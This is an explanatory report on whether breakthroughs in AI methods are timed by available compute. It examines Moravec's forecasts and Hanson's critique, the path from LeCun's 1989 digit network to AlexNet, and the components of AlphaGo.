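# Do breakthroughs in AI methods arrive when enough compute becomes available?

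## The claim that compute sets the timing of new methods

Methods in artificial intelligence (AI) often succeed long after someone first proposes them. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, was a convolutional neural network, a kind of program that could already read handwritten digits in 1989. AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, combined two older methods, neural networks and tree search. Reasoning models, introduced in 2024, are language models that work through a problem at length before answering. They learn by reinforcement learning (training by reward), which is also decades old.

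A common explanation for the timing of AI breakthroughs is that the ideas behind them could not work until computers were fast enough. If so, hardware trends should help to forecast new methods, and most new methods would stop arriving if computing power stopped growing. If the ideas usually lacked something else, such as data or their last details, hardware trends are a poor guide.

### Counting compute

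Compute is the amount of calculation that a computer does or can do, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal points. A shop till that multiplies price by quantity on each of twenty lines of a receipt, then adds up the results, does twenty multiplications and nineteen additions, or 39 FLOP. Speed is measured in FLOP per second. A machine that runs at 10^14 FLOP per second does almost 10^19 FLOP in a day.

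A shortage of compute can hold a method back at any of three stages. Training compute is the FLOP used in the single run that produces the finished model. Experiment compute is the FLOP used in all the trials, including failures, by which researchers find and tune a method. Inference compute is the FLOP the finished system uses to answer a question or choose a move. A network that runs easily on a laptop may have been impractical for years because nobody had enough compute to train it, or to carry out the two hundred failed runs before the one that worked.

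The enabling compute of a method is the least compute at which it beats the best rival method on a given task. A method can work and keep improving but still need more compute than a rival to get the same result. Researchers compare a new method with an old one by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method needs to match the new one. For a scale-dependent method, this gain changes with the amount of compute. On a small machine it may be below 1, meaning that the new method does worse than the old one, so a researcher who tests it there can reasonably drop it.

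A method's enabling compute sometimes becomes available before the method succeeds. The lag is the time between these two events. If the lag occurs because nobody has found the method yet, there is a hardware overhang.

### Three strengths of the claim

The timing claim is that a new method arrives when the compute it needs becomes available. In its strong form, compute alone sets the date. Someone who believes the strong form expects almost no lag between the compute and the method, and no lasting overhang, and thinks it matters little who works on the problem or how many people do.

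The moderate form of the claim is that compute is usually the last missing input, so new methods succeed within a few years of enough compute becoming available. It allows exceptions and some dependence on talent and luck, but a series of cases with ten-year lags would be strong evidence against it.

The weak form of the claim is that a method needs some minimum amount of compute. This is hard to deny but predicts very little, since a method could still arrive thirty years after enough compute became available. People often take evidence that a method could not have run on the computers of 1990 as support for the strong form, when it supports only the weak one.

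### What "available" means

Compute can be called available when the hardware exists somewhere, when one research group can afford it, or when somebody actually pays to use it on the problem in question. These dates can be decades apart. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that general computer power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a single AI program barely moved from 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second). Because funding shrank while the number of research groups grew, the price of the machine an AI researcher could get fell as fast as machines improved. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, puts that price at $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 later in that decade.

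Chess was the exception because computer makers wanted the publicity and lent chess programmers their best machines. Chess programs ran on supercomputers, while robots ran on computers that performed 1 million instructions per second (1 MIPS).

In 1998 an AI program still typically had only 500 MIPS, while the fastest supercomputers did a few million. Moravec did not expect anyone to use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one human while physicists were waiting for it. At the yearly doubling he reported for AI machines, a gap of several thousandfold would take about twelve years to close. The year in which the compute for a method "became available" can therefore shift by a decade, depending on whether one counts the fastest machines or those typically used for AI.

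### Moravec's argument

Moravec argued that AI performance improves at the same pace as researchers' hardware, and his best evidence came from thirty years of computer vision. With 1 MIPS, a program could track a white line or a white spot on a mottled background. With 10 MIPS, it could follow complex patches of grey, which was enough for cruise missiles and the first self-driving vans. With 100 MIPS, programs followed roads, as Carnegie Mellon's Navlab vehicles did on long trips. He estimated that 1,000 MIPS would be enough for a coarse three-dimensional sense of the surroundings. He also estimated that finding objects in clutter would take 10,000 MIPS, based on programs that already did this at 10 MIPS but took about an hour.

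As that last step shows, Moravec's steps are mostly thresholds of inference compute, set by the need to respond in real time. The method for finding objects in clutter already worked, but it was too slow to be useful to a moving robot. The steps are weaker evidence about training or about how long researchers took to find the methods.

He did have evidence that the best kind of method depends on the computer's speed. At 1 MIPS, the best programs were hand-crafted. By 100 MIPS, there were so many parameters to set that learning programs set them better than "the overburdened programmers" could. Programs for reading printed text followed this pattern. The good ones of the late 1980s, running at 10 MIPS, used hand-built detectors for parts of letters, and trainable programs appeared once computers passed 100 MIPS. The timing claim is that new methods displace old ones in this way, soon after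 the hardware allows it.

Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by starting with the retina, whose function biologists understood well enough to compare with a program. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. As a check, he used Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It did the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his estimate, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This check is weak because nobody had measured the fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth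 would have sounded just as plausible.

He thought supercomputers would pass 100 million MIPS within about a decade and cheap machines would reach that speed in the 2020s. In his view, only the second date mattered, because machines with human abilities would make economic sense only when they were cheaper than humans, at a price of, say, $1,000.

Moravec disagreed on this with his doctoral adviser, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. McCarthy believed that existing computers were sufficient and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins" in the joke Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. By the same account, in 1974 Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 10^12 operations per second and thought a programme on the scale of Apollo could reach that in ten years. By 1998 he had raised the estimate to 10^14 (100 million MIPS) and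 moved the date to about 2030. Hardware costs were falling a hundredfold per decade when he started, so the higher estimate accounts for perhaps ten of the forty-odd years of delay, and most of the rest came from a change in his view of who would pay.

In 2026, Moravec's date looks very good on hardware. The research group Epoch AI estimates that AI chips sold at the end of 2025 delivered about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, a measure that multiplies operations by the number of bits in each. In 16-bit arithmetic, $1,000 therefore corresponds to roughly 9 × 10^13 operations per second, against Moravec's 10^14. This figure assumes peak speed and a fraction of a chip, since each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. The essayist Gwern, in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), calls the 1988 version of the forecast "remarkably accurate". The order in which abilities have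 arrived suits Moravec less well, because language models write code and solve exams while robots, his own subject, still struggle with ordinary physical tasks. But human-level AI in the 2020s no longer sounds eccentric. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, jefftk (2026) notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever better AI systems, to start in 2027.

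Moravec thinks AI is roughly on his schedule, according to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview he gave that year. But he admits he got the method wrong. He expected engineers to write separate modules for separate skills, and he did not take neural networks seriously, although Geoffrey Hinton was developing them on the same corridor. We would expect a correct date and a wrong method if hardware determines the timing and researchers then find whatever method suits it. However, this is a single forecast, and Moravec is inclined to credit luck.

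Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS is the computing power needed to run a mind, whereas today's developers use enormous amounts of compute for training so that models need less to run. He partly anticipated this, imagining factory computers with perhaps 1,000 times the power of a robot's own that would process large training sets and copy the results into every robot. But he based his date on the price of the computer in the robot.

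### Hanson's questions

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whose computer was supposed to determine the rate of AI progress. If it was the median researcher's, he argued, one could greatly speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. If it was the largest computer that any AI researcher had, Moravec needed to show what that was between 1960 and 1990. Hanson thought that some AI researchers had used Connection Machines, computers with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

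Moravec answered the point about Connection Machines from experience. In 1992 he had tried half a dozen ways of running his robot-mapping program on one with 4,096 processors. He never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop workstation, because the processors spent their time waiting for each other's data. So even when an AI laboratory has a powerful machine, its computing power may not be available to a particular method.

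Moravec was at first more evasive about firing people. He said that concentrating all the equipment at 1% of the sites would have given each a hundred times more computing power, about a seven-year advantage, but that the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that by Moravec's logic even this would have been a gain, and asked whether he endorsed it. Moravec answered with a small model in which a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year. The workstation delivers 100 MIPS in year 1, full human performance needs 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. The budget for machines stays the same while fewer and fewer researchers share it.

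| Researchers | Compute per researcher, relative to today | Year in which the hardware suffices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 |

Firing 99% of the field would make the necessary hardware available only six years sooner, because a year of exponential growth has the same effect as doubling the budget. The ten remaining researchers would have to make all the discoveries that a thousand people would otherwise have made in twenty years. Moravec did not believe they could, writing that many contributions depend on luck and that "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

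This gives up the strong form of the claim. If ten researchers with sufficient hardware would fail where a thousand would succeed, progress also depends on trial and error, which can be the bottleneck. Moravec acknowledged this when Hanson pressed him, and defended a moderate form of the claim limited to his own time. He said that other bottlenecks would take over in extreme scenarios, but that computer power was the pacing factor "under current circumstances".

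Hanson pointed out that the model still left out how many trials a discovery takes, what each trial costs and how the number of trials grows with the number of researchers. He also noted that, under the model, if extra researchers could work in parallel without getting in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Nobody thinks this would work, which suggests that some discoveries have to come one after another, and that work done before that day still contributes.

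Hanson also questioned Moravec's choice of examples. Moravec's evidence came from chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting, and many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought processing power limited progress there. They had gone instead into fields where they thought the limit was knowledge, meaning how many facts about the world someone had put into the program. Hanson asked why progress in those fields should track the speed of machines. Moravec replied that Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and McCarthy had made a "giant mistake" in thinking that they could get intelligence from the conscious surface of thought. He said that most thought was unconscious and needed trillions of operations per second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether acquiring the terabytes would also keep pace with hardware. Moravec never gave a definite answer,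 though he granted that bigger systems would need far more data gathering than anyone had yet done.

Hanson was closer to right. Language models eventually acquired the knowledge by training on text from the internet, which required both a great deal of compute and the text itself, which people had written for other reasons.

Another commentator, Anders Sandberg, estimated the brain's computing power by counting signals between groups of brain cells instead of scaling up from the retina. He got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. If computing power doubles every year, that difference delays the forecast by less than seven years, so errors in the estimate of the brain affect it surprisingly little. Włodzisław Duch, who worked on computational intelligence in Poland, objected to the emphasis on speed. He wrote that the Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical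 inferences per second its machines would make, "and not much came out of it". He considered speed "just one necessary condition" and the right structure the other, which is almost exactly the weak form of the claim.

### Sutton's "Bitter Lesson"

People often cite Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) in support of the timing claim. Sutton argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods that use computation, above all search and learning, eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. He wrote that researchers keep building in human knowledge because it helps in the short term, but that over slightly more than the length of a typical project, "massively more computation inevitably becomes available". His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

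Sutton's claim in "The Bitter Lesson" is about which methods win. It would be true whether search and learning took over within one year of the hardware allowing it or within thirty. Sutton observes that Go followed the pattern of chess 20 years later and does not try to explain the interval. He does touch on timing when he writes that building in human knowledge turned out to be wasted effort once computing power was plentiful and somebody had found the means to use it well. The claim about timing concerns how long it takes to find those means.

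### Five tests

No single fact about a case will settle which form of the claim fits it. Five questions do most of the work.

1. Did earlier attempts fail for want of scale? It is not enough that they were small and failed. The best evidence is an old method that begins to win when someone gives it more compute and changes little else. If nobody had tried the idea at all, its absence explains the delay at least as well as a shortage of compute does.

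2. Did success follow soon after the threshold? The answer depends on whether one dates the threshold from the first machine that could do the job, from the first that a research group could afford, or from the first that somebody paid to use. A lag of a few years fits the moderate form, and a lag of fifteen fits only the weak one.

3. Did several groups get there at once? Hardware reaches most laboratories at about the same time and price, so if it was the last missing input, independent groups should succeed within a year or so of each other. They also read the same papers and download the same data, however, and a shared idea can produce the same bunching. One group arriving years ahead of everyone else points to an unusual insight or an unusual budget.

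4. Would the modern method have failed on older machines? This one is open to experiment, since anyone can run today's method with the compute of 1995 and compare it with the best programs of 1995. If the modern method wins, there was a hardware overhang, and compute was not what people were waiting for.

5. Was any other input missing? Candidates include training data, software that makes the hardware usable, small tricks that keep training stable, and a benchmark on which success would show. When two inputs arrive together, as fast chips and large datasets did in the years before 2012, the date alone cannot tell them apart, and one has to find a case or an experiment in which only one of them changed.

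## Deep convolutional networks, from 1989 to ImageNet in 2012

### How a convolutional network works

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the total. Training adjusts the weights. In the simplest design, every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. For images, this requires a huge number of weights, and the network has to learn to recognise the same pen stroke separately in each place it might appear.

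A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights across the whole image. Yann LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Laboratories described such a network for reading handwritten digits in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*. A unit in its first layer receives a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, so it has 25 weights and one added constant. It might respond strongly when the patch contains the end of a vertical stroke. The network applies the same 26 numbers to 576 overlapping patches, which gives a 24-by-24 map of where that feature occurs. If each of the 576 units had its own weight for each of the 784 input pixels, the map would need about 450,000 weights.

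The next layer averages each 2-by-2 block of the map. This throws away the exact position of the feature, which helps because a 7 is still a 7 if its strokes move slightly. Later layers apply new filters to the smaller maps and so respond to combinations of strokes. The last layer has ten units, one for each digit. The network has 98,442 connections but only 2,578 separate weights. Le Cun and colleagues wanted as few weights as possible, because a network with too many can memorise its training examples and fail on new ones.

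Backpropagation is the procedure that finds good weights. The program runs a labelled picture through the network and measures how far the ten outputs are from the right answer. For every weight, it then calculates whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller. It starts with the last layer, which affects the error directly, and works backwards, using the chain rule of calculus to calculate each layer's figures from those of the layer after it. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error and goes on to the next picture. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so learning from a picture takes about three times as much compute as reading it. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation popular in 1986. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*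 points out that they were not the first to find it.

### The 1989 network, then and now

LeCun's group described a slightly earlier version of the digit reader in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989). Training it took 23 passes through 7,291 digits, which ran for three days on a Sun workstation. It then misread 102 of 2,007 new digits, or 5%. Reading one digit takes about 64,000 multiplications, each followed by an addition, so the training run used roughly 6 × 10^10 FLOP. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt this version in 2022.

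Even then, there was enough compute for inference. The companion network classified more than 30 digits a second on a signal-processing chip plugged into a PC. By the mid-1990s banks were using LeCun's technology to process cheques.

Karpathy's copy trained in 90 seconds on a laptop without using its graphics processor, about 3,000 times faster than the original. It made 82 errors. The copy matches the original only approximately, because the original digits seem to be lost and Karpathy had to shrink digits from a later collection. He then added modern techniques one at a time without changing the network's layout or size.

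| Version (each row keeps the changes above it) | Passes through the training digits | Errors on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 network, rebuilt | 23 | 82 |
| Modern formula for measuring the error | 23 | 87 |
| Modern rule for adjusting the weights | 23 | 72 |
| Training digits shifted at random by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout and rectified units | 80 | 32 |

Dropout switches off random units at each training step, which makes it harder for the network to memorise examples. A rectified unit outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise, replacing the S-shaped curve used in 1989.

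The final version makes 32 errors instead of 82, about 60% fewer, and reads a digit just as quickly. It needs almost four times as much training, which would have taken the Sun nearly twelve days. Karpathy judged every change on the same 2,007 digits, which makes the result look slightly better than it is, but the drop in errors is too large to be luck. So there was a hardware overhang in digit reading in 1989, because the machine on LeCun's desk could have trained a much better reader but nobody knew how to make one.

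More data also helped. Trained on seven times as many digits, the old network made 54 errors, and adding the modern techniques cut that to 24. After that, Karpathy ran short of easy improvements. He concluded that someone in 1989 with today's knowledge would soon have needed a bigger computer, partly because some later inventions, such as residual connections and normalisation, only matter in much larger networks.

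### What had changed by 2012

Recognizing digits involves small images and only ten categories. When LeCun and others tried neural networks on larger and more complex images in the 1990s, the results were poor. By 2008 many researchers had moved to support vector machines, a mathematically tidier way of sorting examples into categories.

Hinton and two of his graduate students in Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet. Its design was close to LeCun's. A network that LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 weights, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. AlexNet trained on 1.2 million photographs for five to six days, using two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, which are made for video games. Based on the cards' top speed, the training took at most 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP, or about twenty million times the compute of the 1989 run. The 1989 run took three days on LeCun's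 Sun workstation, so training AlexNet on the same machine would have taken up to about 160,000 years.

Three things besides raw speed separated Toronto in 2012 from Bell Laboratories in 1989.

The first was software. A graphics card does thousands of small calculations at once, which suits both drawing a scene and training a network. But until Nvidia released its CUDA programming system in 2007, using a card for anything except graphics was awkward work for specialists.

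Researchers also had far more data. Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, began building the ImageNet collection in 2007 and released it in 2009, with about 14 million labelled photographs. Labelled collections had until recently held only tens of thousands of images, according to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012).

The Toronto team also had better training methods. On a set of small photographs, a network with rectified units reached a given training error six times faster than one with the older tanh units, so it needed about a sixth of the compute for that task. Dropout roughly doubled the training time, but without it the network fitted the training photographs too closely. To limit this, the team also trained on random crops and mirror images of them.

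### How big the jump was

In the ImageNet contest, a program gives five guesses for each photograph and fails if the right label is not among them. In 2010 and 2011, every team failed on at least 25% of the photographs. In 2012, AlexNet failed on 16.4%, and a variant also trained on extra ImageNet photographs failed on 15.3%. The second-best team that year failed on 26.2%.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that this jump was worth three years of progress at the earlier rate if progress is measured in percentage points of error, four if it is measured by the logarithm of the error rate, and six if it is measured by the reciprocal. AI Impacts prefers the logarithm or the reciprocal, because cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% is presumably easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. All three estimates are below the ten-year jump that AI Impacts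 was looking for.

This is very weak evidence that progress was smooth. The contest was only two years old, so the "earlier rate" is just the difference between the winning error rates of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. If the 2011 winner had done slightly worse, with an error rate of 27%, the same calculation would make AlexNet a jump of about eight, ten or fourteen years. AI Impacts itself calls the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous".

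### When the compute became available

Several groups trained networks on graphics cards before AlexNet, and their results help show when enough compute became available. In 2006, Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues at Microsoft used a graphics card to train convolutional networks for reading documents, about four times as fast as on an ordinary processor. The speedup was useful, but a researcher could have got the same result on an ordinary processor by waiting four times as long. In 2009, Hinton's group trained a speech-recognition network using CUDA, and Hinton told a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia cards.

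In 2010, Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland used a graphics card to train a large network without any convolution. They used ordinary backpropagation and continually generated distorted copies of the training digits, and they beat all earlier results on the standard test of handwritten digits. This supports the claim that breakthroughs arrive when enough compute becomes available, since a method from the 1980s won mainly because the team made the network bigger and trained it for longer. A year later, the same laboratory's convolutional network, DanNet, won four image-recognition contests (Hsu, 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*). Those contests used smaller collections of images than ImageNet, and most computer-vision researchers kept using their existing methods.

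So for small images, affordable hardware was good enough by 2010 or 2011. For ImageNet the date is less clear. The GTX 580 went on sale in late 2010, less than two years before AlexNet won. But AlexNet won by almost ten percentage points, so a smaller network would probably have won too, and the compute to train it must have been available somewhat earlier. Counting from the release of CUDA, the lag to AlexNet is five years.

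The lag is much longer when counted from the first machine that could have trained AlexNet. ASCI Red, a US supercomputer built to simulate nuclear weapons, passed 10^12 FLOP per second in late 1996. The two gaming cards used to train AlexNet had about three times that speed at their peak. If its processors could have shared the work efficiently, ASCI Red could have trained AlexNet in two or three weeks, some fifteen years early. A lag of fifteen years fits only the weak form of the claim, whereas a lag of two to five years fits the moderate form. The near-simultaneous success of the Swiss and Toronto groups also fits the moderate form, although they were buying the same cards and reading the same papers.

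### What 2012 hardware could have done at any price

Epoch AI asked how large a training run anyone could have carried out on GTX 580 cards with an unlimited budget. As runs grow very large, processors spend more of their time waiting for each other's results, so Epoch AI simulated the data traffic between the cards and looked for the largest three-month run that would keep them above 80% of their achievable speed.

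The answer was 10^26 FLOP, on 16 million cards. One card does at most 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP per second, so 16 million do at most about 2.5 × 10^19. Over three months, or about 8 million seconds, they could do 2 × 10^26 FLOP at top speed, which the losses reduce to the order of 10^26. In the simulation, 1,024 groups of cards each work on different training data. Within each group, the layers are spread over 32 stages, and 512 cards share the calculations of each stage.

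At about $300 each, the cards would have cost roughly $5 billion. Epoch AI compares the result to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, whose cluster of some 20,000 newer chips cost around $400 million. The estimate for 2012 leaves out buildings, networking and electricity, and the cards alone would have drawn about 4 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations. Some of the figures for delays inside the network are guesses. Even if the true cost were $20 billion, a government could have paid it.

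Most of the growth in training compute over the eleven years from AlexNet to GPT-4 came from higher spending. The chips in GPT-4's cluster did perhaps three to five times as many operations per dollar as a GTX 580, while spending on the hardware for a single run rose from about $1,000 to $400 million, a factor of 400,000. Hardware also improved in ways that price per operation leaves out, such as memory and power consumption. People became willing to spend this much because smaller runs had worked.

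The hardware to train GPT-4 existed in 2012, more than a decade early, but no one then had a reason to spend $5 billion on a neural network or would have known which network to train. The strong form of the claim that breakthroughs arrive when enough compute becomes available therefore fails, unless "available" means that someone is willing to pay for it.

### Gwern's argument that failures had to be cheap

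In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern argues that supercomputers of the 1990s could have produced far more impressive AI than they did, but that no owner would have let researchers tie one up for years while they found the small adjustments that make neural networks work. AlexNet needed only a home computer, which he prices at perhaps $1,500.

He explained the reasoning at more length in a 2024 conversation, *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*. Small choices about a network's layout or settings can decide whether it works, and nobody can predict which ones will. A researcher who can afford only a few runs will usually see them all fail and give up. One who can afford hundreds will eventually find something that works, and can then simplify it and learn why. Researchers can't get a large budget until they have a success, and a success takes many failures, so the failures must first become cheap enough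 to need no budget. In this report's terms, the scarce input was experiment compute, and the date that matters is when a graduate student could afford a lot of it.

AlexNet's development fits this well. Krizhevsky had already written software for training convolutional networks on graphics cards. According to Hsu, he then spent about a year adjusting the network and retraining it on a machine in his bedroom at his parents' house. At five or six days per run, a year allows about 65 full runs. ASCI Red, at a third of the speed, would have needed three years to complete the same runs, using the whole machine, with little to show its funders for most of that time.

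Gwern also cites a recollection by Peter Norvig, co-author of the best-known AI textbook. Norvig heard Hinton speak when he was a graduate student at Berkeley, in what he thinks was 1981, and built a neural network with some friends. It learned a toy problem, but on the first real one it ran for a night and another day without settling on an answer, and they went back to other methods. Gwern estimates that the attempt used about 8 × 10^9 FLOP, which a graphics chip of 2020 could do in under a millisecond. Norvig believes that with modern computing power the network would have succeeded in seconds. That is hard to know because, if he has the year right, this was five years before backpropagation became popular, and a network with a poor training procedure can fail even on a fast computer.

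Karpathy's experiment is a more serious problem for Gwern. Random shifts and dropout both help on the tiny network of 1989, so researchers could have discovered them there, without a supercomputer or a graphics card. Even at the average rate of improvement between the Sun and Karpathy's laptop, a training run that took three days in 1989 would have taken six or seven hours by 1999. Researchers could therefore have tried and discarded ideas quickly at that scale for more than a decade before Hinton's group introduced dropout in 2012. Gwern could answer that few people were looking, because small networks had no great successes to attract them, and that a trick which prevents ten or even thirty errors on postcodes does not look like the key to computer vision. This is plausible, but it implies that both compute and the number of interested researchers limited progress, much as Hanson had argued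 against Moravec.

### Whether ImageNet was the missing input

The rival account is that a lack of data held back neural networks. Understanding AI argues that even if LeCun had built a large enough supercomputer in the early 1990s, he would not have had enough images to train a network of AlexNet's size. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that labelling ImageNet's pictures with the help of Princeton undergraduates would take more than 18 years. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, cut this to two years.

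AlexNet supports this account, because even with 1.2 million training photographs it memorised too much unless the team used dropout and altered copies of the pictures. A network with 60 million weights would have done much worse if trained on the tens of thousands of images in earlier collections.

However, ImageNet was available to everybody. Support vector machines won the contest in 2010 and 2011, and the 2011 winner barely improved on the 2010 winner. In 2012 the best team without a neural network did no better than the 2011 winner. More data did little for the existing methods. Its value depended on a method that could use it, and that method needed the graphics cards.

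DanNet comes closest to separating the effect of compute from that of data. It won its contests using GPUs but not ImageNet, so convolutional networks could beat their rivals on small images without a giant dataset once compute was cheap. ImageNet was necessary for classifying ordinary photographs into a thousand categories, and for convincing everyone else. When Krizhevsky presented the results in Florence, LeCun stood up in the audience and called them proof.

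People close to these events tend to give compute more of the credit. Norvig, in the interview that Gwern quotes, calls the dataset "really important" but thinks computing power was probably the biggest difference. Sutskever credits both data and compute, along with the conviction that existing methods would work with enough of both. In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, Karpathy is inclined to credit thousands of engineers, including those who built faster chips, CUDA, Google's image search and Mechanical Turk.

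The moderate form of the timing claim fits this case fairly well, but data mattered as well as compute. Cheap hardware for small images and a large collection of photographs arrived within about two years of each other, and AlexNet followed within about another two years. The computing power and the labeled photographs could both have been available earlier at a higher price. Somebody could have paid for a year on a supercomputer in the late 1990s and hired enough people to label a million photographs. Li recalls that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data", and most of them also lacked confidence in neural networks.

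## Why AlphaGo came in 2016 and not earlier

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to control more territory than the other. AlphaGo, a program by the London laboratory DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. By then, people had been writing Go programs for almost fifty years. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the first to 1968 and estimates that programs had overtaken human beginners by 1987.

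Go is hard for computers because a player typically has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 turns, compared with 35 moves and 80 turns in chess. Chess programs look several moves ahead and then judge the position largely by counting pieces. In Go, the number of stones is a poor guide to who is winning, and nobody had found a good rule to use instead.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search through possible continuations. One of them, the policy network, is a convolutional network with 13 layers that takes in the board as if it were an image and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to predict strong amateurs' moves in 28 million positions from KGS, an online Go server. A copy of this network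 then played 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves from its wins more likely. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

The value network estimates who will win from a given position, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the stronger policy network had played against itself.

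Monte Carlo tree search combines the two networks. It runs many simulations, each of which adds a little information to a tree of possible continuations.

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the most promising move at each step until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. It judges the position there in two ways. The value network gives its estimate, and a much cruder and faster policy plays the game out to the end, which is called a rollout. The program averages the two results.
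3. It adds this average to the record of every move on the path.
4. When the search has visited a position often enough, the program adds it to the tree, and the policy network gives its moves their probabilities.

In the first step, "most promising" means the move with the highest score on this formula:

score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the simulations that included the move, P is the probability from the policy network, and N is the number of times the search has tried the move. The total is the number of visits to all the moves in that position. The constant c, which DeepMind set to 5, controls how much the program explores. The second term is a bonus for moves to which the policy network gives a high probability but which the search has seldom tried.

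Suppose a position has three legal moves and the search has made 100 visits.

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 74 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.32 | 19 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.08 | 7 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The next simulation tries B, even though A has done better so far. If the value network then gives −0.2 and the rollout ends in a loss (−1), the result is −0.6. B's average falls to 0.16 and its bonus shrinks slightly, so its score drops to 0.93 and the following simulation goes back to A. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits, which here is A.

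Silver and colleagues measured what each part of AlphaGo contributed by testing the program without it. They used Elo ratings, in which a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four. On one machine with 48 processors and 8 graphics cards (GPUs), the full program had a rating of 2,890. The rating fell to 2,416 without the value network, to 2,177 without rollouts, and to 2,077 with a simple pattern-matcher in place of the policy network. With neither network, it was 1,457. Crazy Stone, the best earlier program they tested, had a rating of 1,929, so AlphaGo would have been the strongest of these programs even without the value network, its most original part.

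### How old the parts were

Bernd Brügmann proposed choosing Go moves by random playouts in 1993. By 2003, programs using this method played at the level of a weak amateur. The tree-search form dates from 2006, when Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, published one version and Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published another.

The years just before 2006 count against the strong form of the claim that breakthroughs arrive when enough compute becomes available. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, faster processors did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006. Chess programs could use the extra speed to look further ahead, but Go programs had no effective way to use it until Monte Carlo tree search, which was also easy to spread over many processors. The faster hardware was therefore available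 for several years before someone found a Go algorithm that could make good use of it.

Learning from self-play is older still. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned partly by playing itself in the 1950s, and Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon reached master level at backgammon this way in the early 1990s. In 1994, Nicol Schraudolph and colleagues used self-play to train a small convolutional network on Go, and it beat a simple program called Wally. Markus Enzenberger's NeuroGo (1996) played about evenly with GnuGo, a standard free program, on a small 9-by-9 board, but on the full board it was no better than a casual player.

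### Predicting the expert's move

Of AlphaGo's components, the network that predicts expert moves changed most between 2006 and 2015. Ilya Sutskever, who later co-created AlexNet, built one with Vinod Nair in 2008. It had two layers, with fifteen filters in the first and one in the second, and fewer than 10,000 weights. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) reports that this network predicted 34% of expert moves and that several such networks combined predicted 37%. Crazy Stone predicted about 35% using a large table of common stone patterns, and the best pattern-based method had reached 41% by 2013, so there was little reason to prefer networks based on these results.

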